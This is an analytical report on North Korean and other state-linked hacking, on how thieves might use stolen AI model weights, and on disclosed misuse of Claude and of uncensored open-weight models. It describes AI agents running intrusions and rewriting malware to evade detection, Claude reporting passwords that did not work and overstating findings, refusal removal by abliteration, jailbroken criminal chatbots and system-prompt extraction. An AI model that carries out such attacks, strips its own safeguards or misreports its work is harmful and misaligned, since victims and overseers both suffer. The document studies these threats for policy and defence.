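In February 2016 the hackers used the Bangladesh central bank's credentials to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the requests on a Thursday evening. Bangladesh's weekend starts on Friday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the money was going. Banks stopped most of the transfers, including one that was caught because "foundation" was misspelled. But $81 million, according to DW, reached accounts in Manila, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

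WannaCry, released on 12 May 2017, was a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. It locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded at least $300 in bitcoin per computer to unlock them. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A British researcher halted the main outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The hackers collected only about $140,000, partly because they had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid.

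The US National Security Agency discovered the software flaw that let WannaCry spread, kept it secret and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, got hold of the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later North Korea was using it to extort money from hospitals.

On 21 February 2025 the hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Fortune (2026) reports, citing the FBI, that they got in by compromising the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used. The second group of intruders at Fireworks AI also got in through a supplier.

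On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The largest known crypto theft until then was from Bybit, 20 months earlier. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Global action needed against North Korean hacking* (2026), the hackers used a fake job offer to plant malware on an employee's computer, and used AI to obtain the keys for distributing software.

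The day after the Binance theft, the tracing company TRM Labs estimated in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that the country's hackers had taken $7.4 billion so far in 2026. The Binance theft accounts for 86 per cent of that. Without it, the total would be about $1 billion, half the roughly $2 billion stolen in 2025. Five thefts make up 71 per cent of everything TRM Labs has attributed to North Korea since 2017. These totals are rough. TRM Labs' figures imply that $5.4 billion had been stolen by the end of 2025, while its competitor Chainalysis put the total at $6.75 billion, according to PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026).

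### Why the state does it, and where the money goes

International sanctions over North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes have cut off most of its legal exports, and theft replaces some of the lost income. In VOA's *North Korea's Binance hack raises global financial security concerns*, Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at TRM Labs, called cybercrime the government's largest source of foreign currency. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the Binance theft at 22 per cent of the country's 2025 gross domestic product. Companies and courts have since frozen nearly half the money, so the government could get at most about 12 per cent of GDP before it pays the launderers.

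Those launderers are mostly private criminals, so even a theft that a government orders can depend on criminals who don't work for it. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told VOA that the hackers passed the Binance money to Chinese money launderers within minutes. By late November, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*, more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without checking who its users are, though that figure may count some money more than once. Another $342 million had gone through a service that mixes different people's coins to hide their origin.

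A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that, according to one member state, cybercrime paid for about 40 per cent of North Korea's work on weapons of mass destruction. The evidence for that figure is not public, and nobody outside the government can trace stolen money to particular weapons. But the exact route matters little, because stolen money spent on food or fuel frees other money for weapons.

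### What governments have tried

American officials have become much faster at naming North Korea publicly.

| Operation | Amount taken | First formal US accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | $81 million | September 2018 | 2 years 7 months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | About $140,000 | December 2017 | 7 months |
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | February 2025 | 5 days |
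| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | October 2026 | 2 days |

Being exposed publicly has not made the thefts smaller, since the Binance hackers took almost 80 times as much as the Bangladesh Bank hackers. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the latest accusation as "absurd rumors". On the day the FBI issued its statement, President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). Investigators could move quickly because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, but there is no public record of who copies a model's weights.

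U.S. prosecutors charged one hacker, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018 and added two colleagues in 2021, in a case that covered the Bangladesh Bank theft and the WannaCry attack. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Indicts North Korean Hackers in Theft of $200 Million* (2021) reports that the three were accused of stealing about $200 million and trying to steal over $1.2 billion more. Indictments work better on people who live or travel where police can arrest them. None of the three has stood trial, but the United States did catch a Canadian-American who had laundered money for the hackers and who pleaded guilty, as CyberScoop reported.

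The United States put sanctions on the Lazarus Group itself in 2019. On 28 October 2026 it added ten people and one organisation for helping North Koreans get remote computing jobs at American companies under false identities, according to Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The hackers robbed Binance the next day. They must have prepared that theft long before, so the timing says little about whether sanctions work. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs made a modest case for them in The Korea Times' *S. Korea should deepen work with US, Japan on sanctions against NK* (2026): "Sanctions don't stop a hack, but they raise the cost of cashing out." (His company sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, which such sanctions make more valuable.)

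Freezing the money has achieved the most. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that less than 4 per cent of the stolen money was frozen. After the Binance theft, the United States helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or about 46 per cent of the loss, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The difference is largely because much of the Binance money was in stablecoins, which the issuing company can disable remotely, whereas Bybit lost mostly ether, which has no issuer. Getting money back takes longer. The first repayment to Binance was $27.8 million, less than half a per cent of its loss, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

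It is hard to judge whether any of this has reduced theft, because a few huge operations dominate the totals. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) reported that North Korea had stolen $643 million in the first half of 2026, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier, but theft on one night in October erased that apparent progress. Since 2016, the hackers have also moved from banks to crypto exchanges, and in 2025 they took more money in far fewer known attacks.

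### Why threats don't work on North Korea

Threats of punishment work only if there are punishments left to impose. When the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry, Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, admitted that "we don't have a lot of room left here to apply pressure". North Korea had little foreign trade to lose by then. Most of what remains is with China, which has been reluctant to cut it off. That trade was worth $2.27 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. North Korea's hackers took nearly three times as much from Binance in one night.

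The hackers have little to fear from foreign courts. They work from North Korea or, according to American prosecutors, from China and Russia, and none of the three governments is likely to hand them over. Refusing an order from their own government would be far more dangerous for them than an American arrest warrant.

Military force would be out of proportion to a theft that kills nobody, especially when the victim is a private company that can cover its customers' losses, as Binance did. It would also be reckless, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and its artillery can reach Seoul, one of the world's largest cities. Syria's government faced airstrikes after two chemical attacks that killed dozens of people, but no cyber theft has come close to provoking a military response like that.

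Governments weigh even mild penalties against other aims. In October 2026, South Korea's foreign ministry proposed new sanctions on North Korean hacking after a landmine injured three South Korean soldiers. The unification minister reportedly objected that hacking had nothing to do with the mine. The government dropped the idea, and the Binance loss followed within weeks.

The thefts would be profitable even if most attempts failed. Suppose an operation costs $10 million, RAND's upper limit for an OC4 attacker, and has a 5 per cent chance of stealing $1.5 billion. Suppose also that freezes and launderers' fees consume 80 per cent of the proceeds. The average return is 0.05 × $1.5 billion × 0.2, or $15 million, for an average profit of $5 million per attempt. The inputs are invented, but they show why North Korea might keep trying after many failures. Better security at exchanges would help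 more than another indictment, because the same operation would lose money on average if its chance of success fell to 3 per cent.

### Hackers who serve two masters

North Korea's hackers are state employees who steal on orders, whereas hackers who spy for other governments often steal for themselves as well.

The hacking group APT41 includes Chinese contractors who spied for the state and robbed video game companies. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men with attacks on more than 100 organisations. Some of the men stole virtual game currency to sell, and others used ransomware against a charity that fights poverty. Prosecutors said one of them had boasted that his ties to China's Ministry of State Security would protect him. In 2019 the security company FireEye had reported in *Double Dragon* that the group used secret software, normally reserved for espionage, in what looked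 like theft for personal gain. Contractors who used a stolen AI model for the state could also use it for private work, and more easily if they could log in to it from home.

Evil Corp began as a Russian criminal gang. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the gang had used its software to steal more than $100 million from banks and their customers, and that its leader, Maksim Yakubets, had also worked for Russia's domestic intelligence service, the FSB. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had asked the gang to spy on and attack NATO members, and that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB officer, had used his influence to shield it after the US imposed sanctions. The sanctions hurt Evil Corp because American victims could no longer legally pay it a ransom, and it had to keep changing the names of its ransomware. Sanctions have had less effect on North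 Korea, which steals directly from cryptocurrency exchanges and so doesn't need victims to agree to pay.

Iran's Pioneer Kitten group broke into networks and sold the access to ransomware gangs or shared it with them. In August 2024 the FBI and two other American agencies reported that its members helped several gangs lock victims' files in return for a share of the ransom. The members hid from the gangs that they were in Iran. The group also stole information for the Iranian government. The FBI judged that the government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried that officials might notice their cryptocurrency payments.

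A state directs criminals if it gives them orders, protects them if it shields them from arrest, and tolerates them if it leaves them alone, usually on condition that they rob only foreigners. The same hackers can have one relationship with the government when they spy and another when they steal.

| Hackers | Work for the government | Theft for money | Government's likely part in the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
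| TraderTraitor (North Korea) | The thefts are the work | Cryptocurrency | Directs it |
| Evil Corp (Russia) | Spying on and attacking NATO members | Bank fraud and ransomware | Protects it |
| APT41 (China) | Espionage | Game currency and ransomware | Tolerates it, and some officials may protect it |
| Pioneer Kitten (Iran) | Espionage | Selling access to ransomware gangs | Probably did not approve it |

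The last column is the least certain, because it relies mostly on Western governments' claims about their adversaries. It also matters most for policy, because punishing a government may stop a theft it ordered but can't directly stop one it didn't know about.

### What they could do with a stolen model

For cybercrime, dividing the holders of a stolen model into states and non-state groups can be misleading. North Korea has the reach of a state but steals for money, as a criminal gang does. It can attempt to steal weights at OC4, and its fake remote workers could also get jobs inside the company. Chainalysis warned that this kind of fraud already focuses on AI and blockchain companies. North Korea could also afford to run the model. The about $2.4 billion that its hackers still controlled after the Binance freezes would buy 5,000 sets of the sixteen accelerators described in the first section,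 if anyone would sell them. Export controls make buying in bulk difficult, but a front company could rent or smuggle a few servers.

North Korea is also already willing to attempt the crime. It is unclear what a stolen model would add, since the country's hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit without one, as far as anyone knows. A model might help most with the slow work of studying employees, writing convincing job offers and searching for a way in. If the same staff could attempt forty large intrusions a year instead of twenty, with the same odds of success each time, the expected number of thefts would double.

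Other governments might steal a model for espionage but end up supplying it to thieves. A contractor like those in APT41 could use it to steal after work, and an access seller like Pioneer Kitten could rent out time on it. Someone could also leak the whole model, as the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. The NSA is among the world's best-resourced intelligence agencies and had strong reasons to keep that tool secret, yet it failed, so a less capable government's promise to guard a stolen model would offer little assurance.

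A model is in one respect easier to control than a hacking tool, because it needs servers to run. A government that kept the only copy in its own data centre could log every request and notice a contractor looking for ways to hack a casino. These controls would help only if the government wanted to stop such crimes, and they would not prevent theft that the government itself had ordered.

### Can a government answer for its hackers?

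Ties to a state can also make hackers easier to restrain. A lone thief may be hard to find, but other governments can contact a state through its embassies, restrict its trade or threaten its leader. International law holds a state responsible for hackers who are its officials or who act on its instructions or under its control. If China stole a model and its contractors used it to rob banks, the victims' governments would at least know which government to confront.

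This has sometimes worked. In September 2015, facing the threat of American sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that China would not steal foreign companies' secrets to help its own businesses. FireEye later found that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. The threat of sanctions explains only part of the decline, because much of it came before the agreement and China was reorganising its army's hackers at the time. By 2018 American officials were complaining of renewed theft. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request, which suggests that it could have acted sooner. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

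China had a large trading relationship to protect, and Russia wanted something from the United States before it invaded Ukraine. North Korea's leaders have less to lose and depend more on the thefts. Governments can also reduce their legal responsibility by keeping hackers at a distance, since tolerating a gang usually doesn't make a state responsible for its crimes. A government that lent a stolen model to contractors could deny, sometimes truthfully, that it had ordered their private thefts.

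## Two misuse campaigns that Anthropic disclosed: Chinese espionage and criminal extortion

In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group and a lone criminal had separately used Claude to break into organisations. Both used accounts that Anthropic could watch and close, rather than a stolen copy of the model. The campaigns allow a rough comparison of how a state and a criminal use the same product before either has its own copy. Almost everything known about them comes from Anthropic, which chose what to publish.

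### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the Chinese campaign, which the company calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI). Investigators noticed it in mid-September 2025. The operators had targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it found and warned victims where it thought appropriate.

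Claude did most of the hands-on work. The operators named a target, and software they had built directed several copies of the programming tool Claude Code to attack it. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Humans decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

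Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions as they could by hand. But Anthropic inferred the figure from the volume and pattern of requests. It also excludes the time the operators spent building their software and whatever other teams later did with the access this group apparently handed them.

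Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though newer models may make fewer of them.

The investigators confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven. The victims included technology companies and government agencies, and Claude extracted proprietary information from at least one technology company.

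### The extortion campaign

The criminal campaign, GTG-2002, appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months earlier. One person used Claude Code to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, and the criminal seems to have chosen victims from the results rather than in advance.

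The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods. Claude then helped decide how to break in, which data to take and how much to demand. It read the stolen financial records to work out what a victim might pay, and drafted ransom notes that mentioned the victim's financial figures. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

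Anthropic also gives no percentage for Claude's share of the work, and its account of the human's role has changed. OODA Loop relays an interview in which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, to show how much further the Chinese group had gone, Anthropic wrote that humans in the summer's cases had been "very much still in the loop". These descriptions could both fit a campaign in which a person gave directions and the model carried them out, but the first suggests much less human involvement than the second.

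| | GTG-1002 | GTG-2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attribution | Chinese state-sponsored group | One criminal |
| Targets | About 30, chosen by the operators | At least 17 potentially affected, found mostly by scanning |
| Claude's share | 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | No figure |
| Human part | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Set the goals and preferred methods |
| Known outcome | A handful of confirmed break-ins | Stolen data and ransom demands; payments unknown |
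| Claude's errors | False and exaggerated findings | Some failed attempts to hide malware from antivirus software |

The table's figures of 30 and 17 count different things, so they do not show that the criminal was more successful. The 30 are organisations that the Chinese group tried to enter, while the 17 are organisations that the criminal may have harmed after scanning thousands of systems. Nobody has published how many organisations the criminal tried and failed to enter.

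### What outsiders could check

Security companies that expose a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the hackers used, so that other defenders can check their systems for the same traces. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 contains no such indicators and names no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission and said existing defences should catch the open-source tools the group had used. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

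The company also corrected its web summary, which had first given the attackers' speed as thousands of requests per second. They made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. In the summary, the company expressed high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but it published no evidence for this. In its September 2026 report, it calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which may be loose wording or a slight retreat from the earlier claim.

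Beaumont's point about ordinary tools weakens Anthropic's account less than the missing evidence does. Anthropic itself stressed that the group relied on open-source tools, and its claim was about how much labour the model saved, which a list of tools can't confirm or refute. LeCun's accusation has some force because Anthropic competes with open models and has an interest in making its safeguards look necessary. But the disclosure also embarrassed the company, because it showed that a hostile group had used Claude against governments until investigators detected the activity.

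### What Anthropic found in 2026

Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). They gave each account a risk score out of 100, adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm the misuse caused or could have caused. GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

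Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random. The most common use was writing malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts did. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those accounts had unusually high risk scores, partly because the scoring gives such techniques extra weight. A more useful finding is that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation).

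Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The most serious espionage case involves a Russian-speaking group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. Microsoft had independently described part of this campaign in July, so outsiders have more evidence about it than they had about GTG-1002.

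Criminals were using similar methods. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist, acting alone, attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them.

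A Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen routes and that all failed. The group wanted access to the model rather than a copy of its weights, but the attacks show that at least one criminal group already thinks an unreleased model is worth a concerted effort.

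A group in Changsha, China, is hard to classify as either state or criminal. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage. The group gathered public documents about the American military and scouted foreign governments' networks, but most of its hands-on break-ins were at companies inside China. In one month, its AI agents also found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit and judged that its developers had used AI to help make it.

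### Scientists, toxins and viruses

Anthropic's September report also presents five cases of people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, in the Washington Examiner, states that researchers used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic did not claim. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly for their safety.

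The work was dual-use, meaning that it could serve medicine or weapons. One group sought a grant to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that might make it spread more easily and escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and a third applicant wanted to study how relatives of the smallpox virus disable the immune system. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes with mostly medical aims. One of those researchers asked Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

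A vague progress report is suspicious, but scientists also hide details from competitors. Anthropic points out that many scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat didn't know what their research was for, so a researcher's good intentions don't rule out a weapons programme. That is true, but the same reasoning would cast suspicion on almost any virologist in a country with an unfriendly government. The five cases are evidence that state-linked scientists want American models for research that could be dangerous, but they don't show that any of those states is making a weapon.

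Claude's contribution also varied. Filters on the stronger models limited the bird flu researcher to two weaker ones, which Anthropic judged mostly saved clerical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted the whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

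### What each kind of user did

The table sorts the main cases from Anthropic's reports of August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. The attributions are Anthropic's.

| Activity | Governments and people linked to them | Criminals, companies and other private users |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | GTG-1002; the Russian group interested in drones; a nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecoms and government databases | The Changsha group, whose ties to the state are unclear |
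| Influence | Russian state media; Iranian propaganda bodies; officials of the United Arab Emirates | Firms in France and Turkey that sold campaigns to clients; political operators in Kenya and Bangladesh |
| Theft and extortion | North Korean hackers, whom Anthropic blocked before they sent a single request | GTG-2002; ShinyHunters affiliates; a ransomware seller in Britain |
| Fraud | North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities | A Chinese studio whose dating apps passed off Claude as human; sellers of stolen card details |
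| Surveillance | Chinese and Iranian security bodies; a consultant to Mali's intelligence service | A commercial vendor profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf |
| Weapons | Chinese military researchers; scientists doing state-backed work on viruses and toxins | Russian freelancers building a drone swarm |

The rocket builders in Houthi-held Yemen could go in either column of the last row. They got as far as test-firing a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

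The fraud cases also differ greatly in scale. The Chinese dating studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The North Korean workers used Claude to do real programming jobs that they seemed unable to do themselves, and sent the wages home. Anthropic found that about 80 per cent of their use was consistent with holding a job.

In the September report, Anthropic separately accuses seven Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, a practice called illicit distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights, so a company that can do it has less need to steal the model itself. Claude's safeguards don't transfer with those abilities.

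### Why the counts are not rates

One might be tempted to count the entries in each column and conclude that governments misuse AI about as often as criminals do. But a case gets into a developer's report only if the user chose that developer's model, the developer noticed, and the developer decided to publish:

published cases = campaigns × share using this developer's models × share detected × share published

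Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | States | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that use AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share using this developer's models | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those detected | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those published | 50% | 5% |
| Published cases | 10 | 10 |

The report would contain ten cases of each, although criminals ran ten times as many campaigns. The company knows only the last of the percentages, and nobody outside it knows any of them.

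Each developer sees few users other than its own. In a January 2025 report on Gemini, Google named Iranian groups as the heaviest users among government-backed hackers. Of the six cases of conventional weapons work in Anthropic's September report, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Both companies may be right about their own customers, but neither has records of criminals using models that nobody monitors.

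People also move between models when one company stops them. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan political operator who kept returning to OpenAI's service, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later came back for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI would not have learned this from a more careful user, and a disciplined intelligence service would keep such work on its own machines.

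Anthropic says the cases it published "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. A foreign spy agency is more notable than a credit card thief, so states probably make up a larger share of the report than of actual misuse. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so any use from there breaks its rules and gives investigators a reason to look more closely.

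For the biological cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search could not have found a terrorist, or a careless laboratory in a friendly country, so it provides no evidence that states are more interested in biological weapons than terrorists are.

Attribution is another source of error. Anthropic reports high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were behind one influence campaign, medium confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese monitoring operation, and low confidence that a contractor was recruiting Uyghurs in Syria for Chinese state security. For many other cases it gives no confidence level. The company can see what users type, where they connect from and how they pay, but users can fake much of this. Some gave themselves away by mentioning their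 employer or uploading official documents, so the reports may over-represent careless users.

None of this means the cases are false. Anthropic published internet addresses and account names for many of the September claims, and journalists had already investigated some of the same organisations. The National (2026) quoted an anonymous X user's complaint that the claims "cannot be verified", which is too sweeping. The biological cases are the hardest to check, because Anthropic withheld almost everything that would identify them.

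### Which comparisons hold up

GTG-2002 and the French-speaking activist each showed that one person with a commercial model can attack many organisations at once, though nobody knows how many others have tried. Governments have used the same model in similar ways. One case is enough to show that something is possible, so these findings would hold even if Anthropic had published only a small fraction of what it saw.

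Anthropic's broader claim, that intent rather than sophistication is now the main difference between state and criminal hackers, is much less well supported. The most sophisticated state operations are the least likely to run on an American company's servers, so a sample of Claude users leaves out the hackers who would best test the claim. Sophistication differed even within the sample. The Russian group had its own malware for computers and phones, while most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or exposed passwords or keys.

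The difference in aims is more believable. The state cases mostly involve secrets, dissidents and weapons, while the criminal cases mostly involve things someone will pay for. The same division existed long before AI, since hardly anyone except a government wants to monitor all of a country's phones. North Korea is again the exception, because its workers use Claude to earn money as private fraudsters would.

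It is much harder to say how much either kind of user would gain by stealing the model. Both 2025 campaigns lost their accounts because Anthropic could see what they were doing, and it could not see what a thief did with a private copy. But losing an account is often only a nuisance. The operators of the platform used by the chikungunya researchers were back within days of a ban, and they began sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. For ordinary hacking, a stolen copy would mainly provide privacy and uninterrupted use. It could help the bird flu researcher more, because the filters had kept that researcher from using Anthropic's strongest models.

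## Criminals with uncensored open-weight models

Criminals can already download thousands of uncensored models for free. These are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. As with a stolen frontier model, no company can monitor a criminal's requests or cut off his access, the way Anthropic closed the account of the extortionist in GTG-2002. Uncensored models are weaker than stolen frontier models would be, but how criminals use them now is a clue to how they would use a stolen one.

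### How many there are, and what they are for

The older way to uncensor a model is to train it further on harmful answers, or on conversations with every refusal deleted. A newer method, abliteration, needs no training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and his colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on one pattern in the numbers it computes while processing a request. Anyone with the weights can find this pattern by comparing what the model computes for harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights to remove it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that abliterated models answered 68 per cent of harmful test prompts, while the originals answered 13 per cent.

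Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or abliterated in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A later search for "abliterated" alone returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Lin and colleagues had already found 11,598 a year earlier, because they also looked for uncensored models whose names and tags didn't identify them as such. They recorded which model and data each developer had used to build 17,104 models. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, they then used software to infer which of the others were too. They tested 84 of the results at random and all were uncensored, so at least about 96 per cent of the total probably were.

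About three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies, made to run on cheaper hardware, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. Most of the models also have little to do with crime as this report defines it. Their developers advertised 3,446 for explicit role-play but only 413, or less than 4 per cent, for offensive hacking. Downloads do not measure criminal demand either. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that Mistral released without safeguards and that many people use as a starting point for ordinary products.

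Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it one of those. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". In early October Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber", but left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same developer.

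Taking down a model achieves little once other people have copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other sites too. When Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to imitate real people, its users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

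### From WormGPT to stolen accounts

The first well-known criminal chatbot was WormGPT, which its creator advertised on a hacking forum in 2023 for about €60 to €100 a month. He claimed to have built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. At least one buyer complained that it performed too badly to be worth the money. The security company Sophos read several criminal forums later that year and found many users who doubted such products or called them scams. The creator closed WormGPT that August, blaming the publicity. According to the security company Trend Micro, he conceded in his farewell message that a jailbroken ChatGPT could do as well or better.

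Other sellers reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks got access to two newer WormGPTs and got both to output their system prompts. One was xAI's closed model Grok, with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. A buyer could not have told from the name whether they were getting a separate model or marked-up access to a commercial one. With the Grok version, xAI could in principle have seen every request.

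| Product | Model behind it | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, according to its seller | About €60 to €100 a month |
| FraudGPT (2023) | Unknown | $200 a month |
| Muah.AI, a sexual role-play app | Uncensored open models; GPT-4 and others for higher tiers | $19.99 to $99.99 a month |
| Abliteration.ai (2026) | Open models with their refusals removed | $20 a month |
| Stolen ChatGPT and Claude accounts (2026) | The commercial models themselves | Up to 97 per cent off |

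Prices for unrestricted models have fallen considerably. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that Abliteration.ai sells its service openly on an ordinary website. The company markets itself to security testers, among others, so its customers are not all criminals.

Many products offer both open and closed models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models. Ten of the applications offered help with hacking or malicious code, and about 71 per cent of the 52 also let customers choose a closed model or one with its safeguards intact. Muah.AI, which has over 14,000 active users and has hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, reserves stronger models such as GPT-4 for customers who pay more. Its customers evidently value a stronger model even when a less restricted one is cheaper.

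The same researchers collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for products like WormGPT, and one user shared a script for running it at home. The market may look small partly because criminals who can follow these instructions don't need to buy anything.

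### Fraud, malware and sexual abuse images

The clearest evidence of serious crime with open models concerns sexual images. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, had warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline. The foundation found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that shared AI-generated abuse images.

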